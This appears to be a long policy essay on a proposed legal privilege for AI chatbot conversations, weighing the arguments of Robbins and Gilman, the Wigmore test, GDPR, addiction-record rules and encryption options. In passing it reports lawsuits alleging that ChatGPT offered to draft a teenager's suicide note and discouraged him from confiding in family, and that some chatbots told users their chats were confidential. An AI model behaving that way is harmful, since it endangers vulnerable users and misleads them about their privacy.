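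The law professor Ira Robbins, who opposes an AI privilege, points out that diaries can be just as intimate, yet courts protect them only with ordinary measures such as redaction and protective orders. A chatbot privilege would cover grief typed into ChatGPT but not the same words in a notebook. Gilman answers that a chatbot draws people out, as a good therapist does. That explains why people tell a chatbot more than they would write down, but it doesn't show that a notebook deserves less respect. The dignity argument probably supports protecting diaries too, which would be a much larger change in the law.

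The argument from unequal access to therapy is harder to answer. About half of the people in the interview study said professional help was unaffordable or otherwise out of reach. One, a college student with a part-time job, had wanted a counsellor but could not afford one. If two parents in the same custody case drink too much and look for help, the one with good insurance may be able to keep a therapist's notes private, while the one who used a chatbot has to hand over a transcript.

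Robbins accepts that this raises a question of equity but sees it as a reason to provide more care. More care would be better than a privilege, though it may come too late for a parent who is in court this year. He also warns that companies might market a privileged chatbot as a "confidential therapist" and discourage people from seeking human help. That is plausible, since some chatbots have already told users that their chats are confidential. At most, the access argument supports a privilege for conversations that take the place of therapy, not for others, such as questions about tax.

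### Robbins's objections

Robbins argues that privileges protect human relationships, not the useful function one side performs. He writes that a calculator can do an accountant's sums, but nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. A therapist has training, a code of ethics and a licence that can be revoked, and can step in when a patient is in danger.

But spouses also have a privilege, and no licensing board holds them accountable for breaking a confidence, so professional accountability can't be a requirement of every privilege. Robbins can still argue that society values marriage for its own sake, as a human bond with moral stakes, and that a ChatGPT subscription is not such a bond. He seems right about general-purpose chatbots. His point is weaker for a treatment program that clinicians designed and monitor, because they could be held accountable for a breach.

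Robbins also objects that nobody owes the user an enforceable duty of secrecy, since an AI company can rewrite its privacy promises. If a court recognised an AI privilege now, the company would still be free to use the conversations in other ways. But a legislature could create the duty and the privilege together. California's confidentiality rules for health-care chatbots already create the duty, though not the privilege. Robbins would let legislatures experiment with narrow protections for therapeutic uses, and his objection is a good reason for judges to leave the matter to legislatures.

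Deciding whether a conversation's purpose qualifies it for privilege is difficult in practice, as it already is with lawyers. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), a federal appeals court refused to protect a company lawyer's conversations with an investment banker about a deal's tax consequences, because the banker was not helping the lawyer understand what the client had said. Robbins thinks courts could not make such judgements across billions of conversations in which people mix medical worries, homework and gossip. Robbins also thinks a "therapy mode" would encourage people to label whatever they wanted to hide as therapy.

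Judges would have to sort only the conversations that someone demands in a lawsuit, not all of the billions that take place. Ward (2025), in *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?*, expects that courts could draw "defensible, if imperfect, boundaries", as they do for lawyers' communications. The work would still be slow, because a year of late-night messages could fill several volumes, while a lawyer's email that mixes legal advice with other matters may run to a page.

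Robbins's remaining worry is that people would hide evidence by putting it into a chatbot conversation. An executive who knew about a dangerous defect could paste the test results into a protected session, describe how anxious they made him, and claim the privilege when an injured customer sued. Ordinary privilege law already prevents the crudest version of this. The test results existed before the conversation, so the customer could still demand them, and the executive would still have to answer questions about what he knew. The customer would lose access only to what the executive told the chatbot. That might include the one frank admission in the case, but privilege would also protect that admission if he had made it to his therapist.

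People would be more tempted to plan a cover-up with a chatbot than with a therapist, because a chatbot is free and always available, while a therapist charges money, remembers what she hears and may object. An exception for planning a crime or fraud would help, but only if the customer's lawyer had enough evidence of one to persuade a judge to look at the conversations.

### Wigmore's four conditions

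When someone asks a federal court to recognise a new privilege, the judge often turns to a test from John Henry Wigmore, the author of a classic American treatise on evidence. As Ward explains, a proposed privilege has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. The communication begins in confidence that nobody will disclose it.
2. That confidentiality is essential to the relationship.
3. The community believes that the relationship should be "sedulously fostered".
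4. Disclosure would injure the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

Many users speak to chatbots in confidence, but the company's terms usually say that others may see the conversation. OpenAI relied on such terms in the lawsuit that it asked a judge to dismiss in August 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action the following month, alleging that OpenAI had misled them and that "strangers" at outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, the conversations were less private than users thought, but OpenAI would be in a weak position to blame users for expecting confidentiality.

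The requirement that confidentiality be essential is harder to meet. Gilman claims that many people's use of AI meets it, but the interviews suggest otherwise, since more than half of the participants confided in a chatbot without taking any precautions. Therapy might not survive a general rule that therapists must testify, but chatbots have attracted hundreds of millions of users without privilege.

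The community also doesn't agree that people should have such relationships with software. Utah allows mental-health chatbots under certain rules and the Arizona House voted heavily for a privilege, while Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy. Ward adds that it isn't clear who the other party to the relationship is. It could be the company or a particular model that the company will replace next year. Without knowing this, a judge can hardly weigh the injury to the relationship against the value of the evidence.

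A general-purpose chatbot therefore fails at least the second condition and probably the third. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to move ahead of the states. It recognised the therapist's privilege after every state had adopted one, and in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990) it refused to create a privilege for academics' confidential reviews of their colleagues. Most courts have rejected a privilege between parents and children. A 2007 law-review article proposed a privilege for search engines, and Ward found no sign that anyone has litigated it.

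A state legislature does not have to follow Wigmore, but federal courts do not apply state privilege law in criminal cases. A California AI privilege would therefore not have helped Rinderknecht, whose federal prosecution prompted Gilman's proposal.

### Which conversations, and whose privilege?

Gilman's setting for protected sessions would be simple for courts to apply, since both the user and the judge could see whether it was on. But people often drift into personal matters while doing something else and wouldn't think to change a setting first. One participant in the interview study said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN." Anyone with something to hide would leave the protection on all the time. Nine of the 21 participants wanted chatbots to detect mental-health conversations and offer privacy options automatically. Automatic prompts would reach more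 of the people who need protection, but the company's software shouldn't decide what a court can see. A judge could treat the setting as evidence of the user's purpose and still look at what the user wrote.

Arizona's test depends on what would have happened with a human professional. Read generously, it applies the exceptions to that professional's privilege as well as the privilege itself. A request for help with a fraud would then be unprotected because a lawyer could not have kept it secret either, and a plaintiff who sued over emotional harm would lose the privilege, as a therapist's patient might. But the test does not specify which professional to use for the comparison. A widower who writes to ChatGPT might otherwise have called a therapist, a priest or his sister, and a conversation with his sister would not be privileged.

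A legislature could avoid the question by protecting only conversations with products that companies offer for emotional support, much as Utah's act defines them, and only if the company accepts a duty of confidentiality. This rule would be clear and would address several of Robbins's objections, but it would not cover most of the people it was meant to protect. In the 2026 study, 74.3% of participants used ChatGPT for emotional support, and far fewer used companion apps than general-purpose products.

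The privilege should belong to the user. The company would need to be able to raise it on the user's behalf, as a therapist does, because it may receive a subpoena before the user hears about it. But a statute should say that the company cannot claim the privilege for its own benefit or keep claiming it once the user has waived it. Neither Altman's post nor the Arizona bill addresses this.

If the parent in the custody dispute held a privilege that followed New Jersey's rule for therapists, conversations with the consumer chatbot would get roughly the same protection as the therapist's notes. The judge would look first to other evidence of the drinking. The parent could still lose custody, but probably not because of one message typed during a panic attack.

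### What happens after death

Existing privileges usually survive the speaker's death. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege continues after the client dies, partly because clients may worry about their reputation and families as well as their own legal position. In California, a dead patient's personal representative holds the therapist-patient privilege and can claim or waive it.

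The same rule for chatbots would often give control to a close relative, who may be the person the user least wanted to read the conversations. A participant in the 2026 study imagined a loved one going through the phone after a sudden death and called this "my greatest fear". A privilege could not prevent such a search, but a statute could let users name someone else to hold the privilege or direct that nobody may waive it. Barring waiver would cause serious trouble if the family later believed that the chatbot had contributed to the death.

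### Danger to the user or to others

Every serious proposal allows disclosure when a life is at risk. Such disclosures already happen without a privilege. TechRadar reports that in October 2026 a Florida woman faced charges after Anthropic's systems flagged her Claude conversations for human review and the company contacted the police. An employee of Proton, which sells a competing assistant, said she had reportedly used Claude like a diary without knowing that staff could read it.

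Gilman's proposal combines two decisions that the law of therapy can separate: whether the listener may warn somebody, and whether a prosecutor may later use the words at trial. Some federal courts let a therapist report a patient's threat but still bar the therapist from testifying. An AI privilege could work the same way. The company could disclose what the police need to prevent the harm, but courts would exclude the message from a later trial unless the user had been planning a crime. People frightened by their own thoughts would then risk less by describing them.

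The words "or has already caused harm" are a bigger problem. *Tarasoff*, the California case on therapists' duty to protect potential victims, concerned future danger. A patient can generally tell a therapist about an assault from ten years ago without the therapist reporting it, although child abuse is a common exception. Gilman would require an AI company to disclose the same confession. Taken literally, the clause could also cover a user who admits to having driven drunk and injured a friend, or who has harmed only herself. People with the most to confess would get less protection than a therapist's patient, which is hard to reconcile with an argument based on candour. Limiting the clause to immediate danger would fix most of these problems.

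### Would the privilege protect the user or the company?

Robbins's most serious objection is that an AI privilege would mainly shield AI companies from scrutiny. Lawsuits over suicides are a good test of this objection, because the transcript records the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. Sievers describes a case in which ChatGPT offered to draft a teenage boy's suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his relatives. Without the transcript, a family would have almost no way to prove this.

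In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025, are suing the company in a California state court. They found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, and their complaint quotes them extensively. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If those conversations had been privileged, and the privilege had belonged to Adam and passed to his parents as his representatives, they could have waived it and brought the same case. If OpenAI could have claimed the privilege in its own right, or if nobody could have waived it after Adam's death, the company might have kept its chatbot's words from the jury.

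Even a well-drafted privilege would not keep the rest of Adam's conversations from OpenAI's lawyers. California's therapist-patient privilege does not apply when parents sue over a patient's death and make the patient's mental condition an issue in the case. An AI privilege with the same exception would let OpenAI search the transcripts for other causes of Adam's distress. That is fair to a defendant, but the privilege would then do little to protect his privacy in the case where the conversations mattered most.

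The company would benefit more from a privilege if its holder was not on the plaintiffs' side. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, an AI privilege would have belonged to the killer or the killer's estate, which would have had no obvious reason to waive it. OpenAI could have argued that the survivors and families suing it had no right to use any of the conversations. An exception for planning a crime would let the plaintiffs use some of the messages, but it might not cover earlier ones about rage or isolation, which could show what the company should have noticed.

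Privilege would also hinder government cases. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating the mass shooting at Florida State University. The attorney general wants a law that would make companies pay heavy fines and compensate victims when their chatbots take part in crimes. A state could hardly enforce that law without reading what the chatbot told the user who committed the crime.

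Robbins is most persuasive about cases where plaintiffs need evidence of a pattern. To show that ChatGPT often responded badly to suicidal teenagers and that OpenAI knew it, the Raines would need other teenagers' conversations. The privilege for each conversation would belong to a stranger who had not waived it, and OpenAI would be entitled, perhaps obliged, to claim it for all of them. Removing the names might not be enough, because courts disagree about whether a medical privilege still applies to records that no longer identify the patient. A rule intended to protect thousands of vulnerable users could therefore prevent anyone from finding out how ChatGPT had responded to them.

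A legislature could write an exception to the privilege for claims against the AI company. A judge could then order a limited, de-identified sample of conversations for the lawyers and experts in the case and bar them from using it elsewhere. Regulators could have similar access. A woman's conversations would stay out of her divorce but could still be used, without her name, in a lawsuit over the chatbot's safety. She would have to accept that strangers might read them, as strangers read users' conversations in the copyright litigation that led Altman to ask for a privilege in 2025.

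## What could protect these conversations without a privilege?

A confidentiality statute could limit what an AI company keeps and require a judge's approval before anyone else sees it. Encryption could leave the company with nothing readable to hand over. Neither would necessarily protect the copy on the user's phone, which is usually the easiest for an opponent in court to get.

### Robbins's confidentiality statute

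Robbins would have legislatures write confidentiality rules instead of a privilege for settings where people predictably reveal very sensitive information, such as mental-health self-help, crisis support and resources for survivors of sexual assault. AI companies would collect less data, delete it sooner by default, supervise their contractors and train on sensitive conversations only if the user opted in. Regulators could penalise a company that misleadingly called its chats "privileged" or "confidential".

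Robbins also wants transparency reports, independent audits and enforceable remedies to prevent what he calls "privacy theater". Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a practice that an auditor might question. Under OpenAI's terms at the time, the company could train on a whole conversation if the user clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, even if that user had opted out of training. Anthropic could keep rated conversations for up to ten years. Few people who rate a comforting reply would expect either result.

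A company can change its own settings more easily than it can change a statute. In July 2026, ChatGPT still asked by default before using connected health data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, new connections since 14 September follow the user's general setting for plugins. Unless the user changes that setting, ChatGPT can use the data without asking each time. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to allow use without asking each time. A statute requiring separate consent could have prevented the change for everyone else.

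Robbins is less specific about lawsuits. He proposes "limited, judicially supervised access pathways for emergencies and serious cases" but doesn't define a serious case. If a custody dispute counts, his proposal might do little for the parent who told a consumer chatbot about heavy drinking, because judges can already review messages privately and order redactions. Storing conversations for less time would help more, since the company might have erased the conversation before anyone demanded it.

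Judicial supervision can also be too slow in an emergency. If a user writes that she has just taken an overdose, she could die while the company waits for a judge. A statute could let the company call an ambulance first and have a judge review the disclosure afterwards.

### What the GDPR changes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category. Article 9 forbids companies to process it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Unlike HIPAA, this rule does not depend on whether a health-care organisation holds the data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's highest court held that details customers enter when they order pharmacy medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. A message to a chatbot about panic attacks almost certainly counts as health data too.

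The GDPR also limits how long companies may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased. But the ban in Article 9 does not apply to processing necessary for legal claims, and the right to erasure has a similar exception. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the same court held that before ordering a party to produce a document, a national judge must weigh the interests of the people whose data it contains. The judge may need to require pseudonyms or other safeguards. This resembles American judges' use of redactions and protective orders, and it does not keep relevant evidence out of court.

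The EU strongly protects personal data but has not created a privilege for AI conversations. Robbins finds this telling, but the comparison is weaker than he suggests because member states mostly write their own rules of evidence. German law, for example, lets psychotherapists refuse to testify about their patients. Litigants in Germany and France also have less need for a privilege because their opponents usually cannot demand broad categories of documents, as Americans can in discovery.

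The GDPR might not stop an American subpoena for a European user's chats. Article 48 restricts data transfers based only on a foreign court's order, but in *Aérospatiale* (1987) the US Supreme Court held that American courts can order a party to produce evidence despite foreign laws of this kind. A judge would consider the European rule but might still enforce the subpoena.

### The rules for addiction-treatment records

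American law already has a stricter model. In the early 1970s Congress worried that people would avoid addiction treatment if their records could be used to prosecute them. The resulting regulations, 42 CFR Part 2, cover federally assisted programmes that hold themselves out as providing diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance-use disorders. Federal assistance includes taking part in Medicare or having tax-exempt status.

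Under Part 2, a programme that receives a subpoena for a patient's records needs the patient's written consent or a special court order before it can comply. The order permits disclosure but does not compel it, so a lawyer who wants to force disclosure also needs a subpoena. In a civil case, the application for the order normally refers to the patient by a fictitious name, such as John Doe, and the patient and the programme get notice and a chance to respond. The judge must find that other ways of getting the information are unavailable or would not work, and that the public interest and the need for disclosure outweigh the harm to the patient and to treatment. The order must limit disclosure to the essential parts of the record and to the people who need them.

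What the patient told the programme in confidence gets more protection still. A judge may authorise its disclosure only in three situations:

- Disclosure is necessary to protect against an existing threat to life or of serious injury, including suspected child abuse or neglect.
- It is necessary to investigate or prosecute an extremely serious crime.
- The patient has offered evidence in the case about what was said.

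Police also need a court order to use the records against a patient, and the suspected crime must be extremely serious, such as homicide, rape or armed robbery. But in a medical emergency, the programme can tell medical staff what they need to know without a court order.

In 2020, Congress strengthened the limits on using substance use treatment records as evidence. Without the patient's consent or a court order, nobody may use the records, or testimony about their contents, against the patient in a civil or criminal case. This comes close to a privilege, but a judge can override it after weighing the interests on each side. *Jaffee* does not allow judges to do that weighing for conversations in therapy.

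A general-purpose chatbot is not an addiction programme, so Part 2 does not cover it. Part 2 could cover the clinic's chatbot in the custody dispute if the clinic had an addiction unit that supplied the chatbot to its patients. The other parent's lawyer would then probably argue that drinking heavily while caring for a child is suspected neglect. The judge would have to decide whether the evidence supported this argument and whether the messages were necessary to protect the child. For the consumer chatbot, showing that the messages are relevant and the request is proportionate is usually enough to obtain them.

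A legislature that extended these rules to chatbots would have to decide whether they also covered the user's copy. If the law restrained only the AI company, the lawyer could still demand that the parent export the chat history. Robbins does not address this problem, which matters more for chatbots than for clinics because most users can download their whole history in minutes.

### How a company can process words it cannot read

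WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's. The company that carries the message never has the key. But a chatbot's model needs the unscrambled text to answer, and the model normally runs on the company's servers. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that this makes the company one of the "ends", so encrypting messages only on their way to OpenAI would not prevent it from giving them to the police.

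One solution is to run the model on the user's phone or computer, so that messages need not leave the device and the company has no copy to subpoena. But a phone can run only a small model, which will usually be less capable than one in a data centre and may respond worse to someone in crisis.

The other solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a server's hardware that processes data without exposing it to the server's operator. Before sending a message, the user's device requests proof of which software is running there. The hardware returns a signed digital fingerprint of that software, and the device compares it with a published list of approved versions. If it finds a match, the device encrypts the message so that only the isolated hardware can decrypt it. The model processes the message there and returns an encrypted reply, and a well-designed system then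 discards both.

The user still has to trust the software on the approved list, since a version that secretly saved every message would also have a valid fingerprint. A fingerprint is of little use if nobody outside the company knows what the software does. Tinfoil (2025), which sells private AI services and so has a commercial interest in the argument, argues that a private ChatGPT would therefore require OpenAI to open its infrastructure to outside inspection.

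The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with this kind of protection. It requires physical access to the server, which makes it impractical for most criminals but not for a company that owns the data centre.

### Products available in 2026

Meta has brought this technology to the largest audience. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) describes a TEE-based system for tasks such as summarising unread messages. In May 2026 Meta used the same system to launch Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with its AI assistant on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations", and says that other companies can still see the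 questions and answers in their own incognito modes.

Outsiders have had some difficulty checking this. Meta publishes records of its approved software in logs hosted by Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the logs in May. Thirty were still in their initial state, and ten had not been set up. This raises doubts about whether the checking system worked at the time, but it does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

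Brave, the maker of a privacy-focused web browser, added a similar feature to its assistant Leo in October 2026. In its announcement, reposted as *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, Brave promises end-to-end encryption and protected hardware for conversations with one open-weight model. Sudhanshu K (2026) writes in *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats with GLM 5.3 Flash* that Brave also uses Oblivious HTTP, which sends each message through a relay. The relay receives the user's internet address but cannot read the message, and the server receives the message without the address. A user who switched to a model without these protections would lose them, perhaps without noticing.

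Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs some requests from Apple devices on the company's servers without making the data broadly available to the company, according to Axios.

### What happened to OpenAI's encryption plans

In August 2025, while a court order required OpenAI to keep deleted and temporary chats, Axios reported that the company was considering encryption for temporary ones. On 12 November, during its dispute over 20 million user conversations, OpenAI said its "long-term roadmap" included encrypting messages on the user's device so that nobody else could read them, "even OpenAI". It said the work was in active development and promised more details "in the very near future".

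Nearly a year later, consumers do not appear to have received this feature. OpenAI's release notes from mid-August to 30 October 2026 do not announce it. On 20 October the company introduced locked chats, which a user opens with a four-digit PIN or the phone's authentication. These chats are hidden from the ordinary history and search, but OpenAI stores them and uses them for training as before, according to Tronco (2026) in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*.

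Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* reports that OpenAI says on its support page that the PIN lock is neither end-to-end encryption nor a way around the company's legal obligations. The lock could still help someone whose partner picks up their phone. A user who resets the PIN loses every locked chat, so the parent in the custody dispute should not reset it while the case is pending.

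OpenAI has made more progress for business customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across several conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer stores the content, though OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI has since added the system to its developer documentation, but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.

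The "customer" here is a business, not the person typing. If a company built an anxiety chatbot on this system, OpenAI might have no readable messages to hand over, but that company could still have every message.

Commercial drawbacks may explain some of the delay. The legal scholar Barczentewicz points out in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* that a company that cannot read its users' chats will find it harder to train new models on them, offer memory or sell some kinds of advertising. OpenAI's release notes since August describe many new features that connect ChatGPT to users' email, calendars, bank accounts and health records, and most of these give the company more data to protect.

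### Where the words can still escape

A subpoena can compel its recipient to hand over only what the recipient has or can get. *AI Privilege*, an explainer from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, presents this as the main advantage of technical protection, because it requires no new legal doctrine. It also lists several ways a readable copy of a conversation can survive.

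The parent's device may hold a copy of the chat. If the parent took a screenshot of a comforting reply, or the app saved the chat on the phone, the other parent's lawyer can demand it. Even if no copy exists, the lawyer can ask the parent under oath what they told the chatbot. A privilege would normally let the parent refuse to answer, but encryption would not.

Information can also leave the protected hardware when the chatbot saves information about a user between conversations or uses an outside tool. If the parent asks an encrypted chatbot to find a nearby alcohol clinic and book an appointment, the search company and the clinic may both keep a record of the request. The chatbot's provider could store saved information on the user's device or encrypt it with a key that only the user has, but outside services would still need to read what the chatbot sends them.

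Records about a conversation can be revealing even without its contents. ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports that WhatsApp can see that someone opened Incognito Chat, but not what they wrote. In a custody case, a log showing that a parent opened it at three every morning might support an argument about insomnia or drinking. The Stored Communications Act would not stop the company from disclosing that log.

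A court might also order a company to weaken its system for future conversations, as Barczentewicz warns. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal judge in California ordered a file-sharing website to start saving visitor data that its servers had held only briefly in memory. An order to redesign an encrypted system would require much more. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way to unlock the phone before the courts resolved Apple's challenge. Barczentewicz concludes that technical protection will probably need a law to defend it.

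### Messages about suicide and violence

Encryption conflicts most directly with human review of dangerous messages. In November 2025, OpenAI promised encryption but said in the same statement that a small team would still review threats to someone's life. OpenAI can keep both promises only if its software releases some messages from the protected system. Users would then have to trust the software to distinguish a suicide plan from a sad poem when it decides which messages reviewers should read.

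Private Safety Processing avoids this by giving OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The business customer can look at the conversation and decide whether to share more. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

This design suits a hospital with its own staff better than a person alone at home. A reviewer could not tell from an alert marked "self-harm, severe" whether the user was in danger, writing a novel or describing something that happened years ago. The chatbot could still offer to message a friend the user had chosen beforehand, but if the user declined, nobody else would know.

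In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that these technologies can support strong safety measures without making human access routine. He also lists unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals and incidents. For someone in crisis, evidence that automated intervention works as well as a trained person would matter more than the quality of the encryption.

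The same secrecy can protect an AI company from scrutiny. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can examine an AI system when the company cannot see what users asked. If Adam Raine's conversations had disappeared when he closed the app, his parents might never have learned what ChatGPT told him. A legislature's exception to a privilege would not help in that case because there would be no transcript to disclose.

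### Who is stopped from seeing the words?

The table compares a user-held privilege modelled on therapy privilege, a statute modelled on the addiction-treatment rules, and a chatbot that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and keeps no readable history.

| Who wants the words | Privilege | Confidentiality statute | Encrypted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent who asks the company | Stopped, unless there is a waiver or exception | Stopped, unless a judge authorises disclosure | Stopped, because the company has nothing readable |
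| An opponent who asks the user | Stopped, with the same exceptions | Stopped only if the statute covers the user's copy | Not stopped if a copy exists or the user can remember |
| Police investigating the user | Usually cannot use the words at trial | Stopped, except for very serious crimes | Stopped at the company, but not on an unlocked phone |
| The company's staff | Not stopped | Limited to permitted uses | Stopped, unless a message leaves the protected hardware |
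| Advertisers | Not stopped | Stopped if the statute bans sharing | Stopped, unless the chatbot sends them data |
| A partner with the phone's passcode | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if the chat has disappeared |

For the parent in the custody dispute, a privilege is the best of the three protections because it covers both copies and the parent's testimony. Encryption is better for someone who mainly fears advertisers, hackers or the company's own employees. Of the three, only a statute could protect people who keep using an ordinary chatbot with a saved history, as most people do now.

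A legislature could also combine a privilege with limits on the AI company's access to chats. The International Center for Law & Economics finds it hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the company reads them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might apply only if the company is technically unable, or legally forbidden, to read protected conversations. That condition would address Judge Rakoff's objection about confidentiality in *Heppner*, but not his objection that a chatbot is not a licensed professional.
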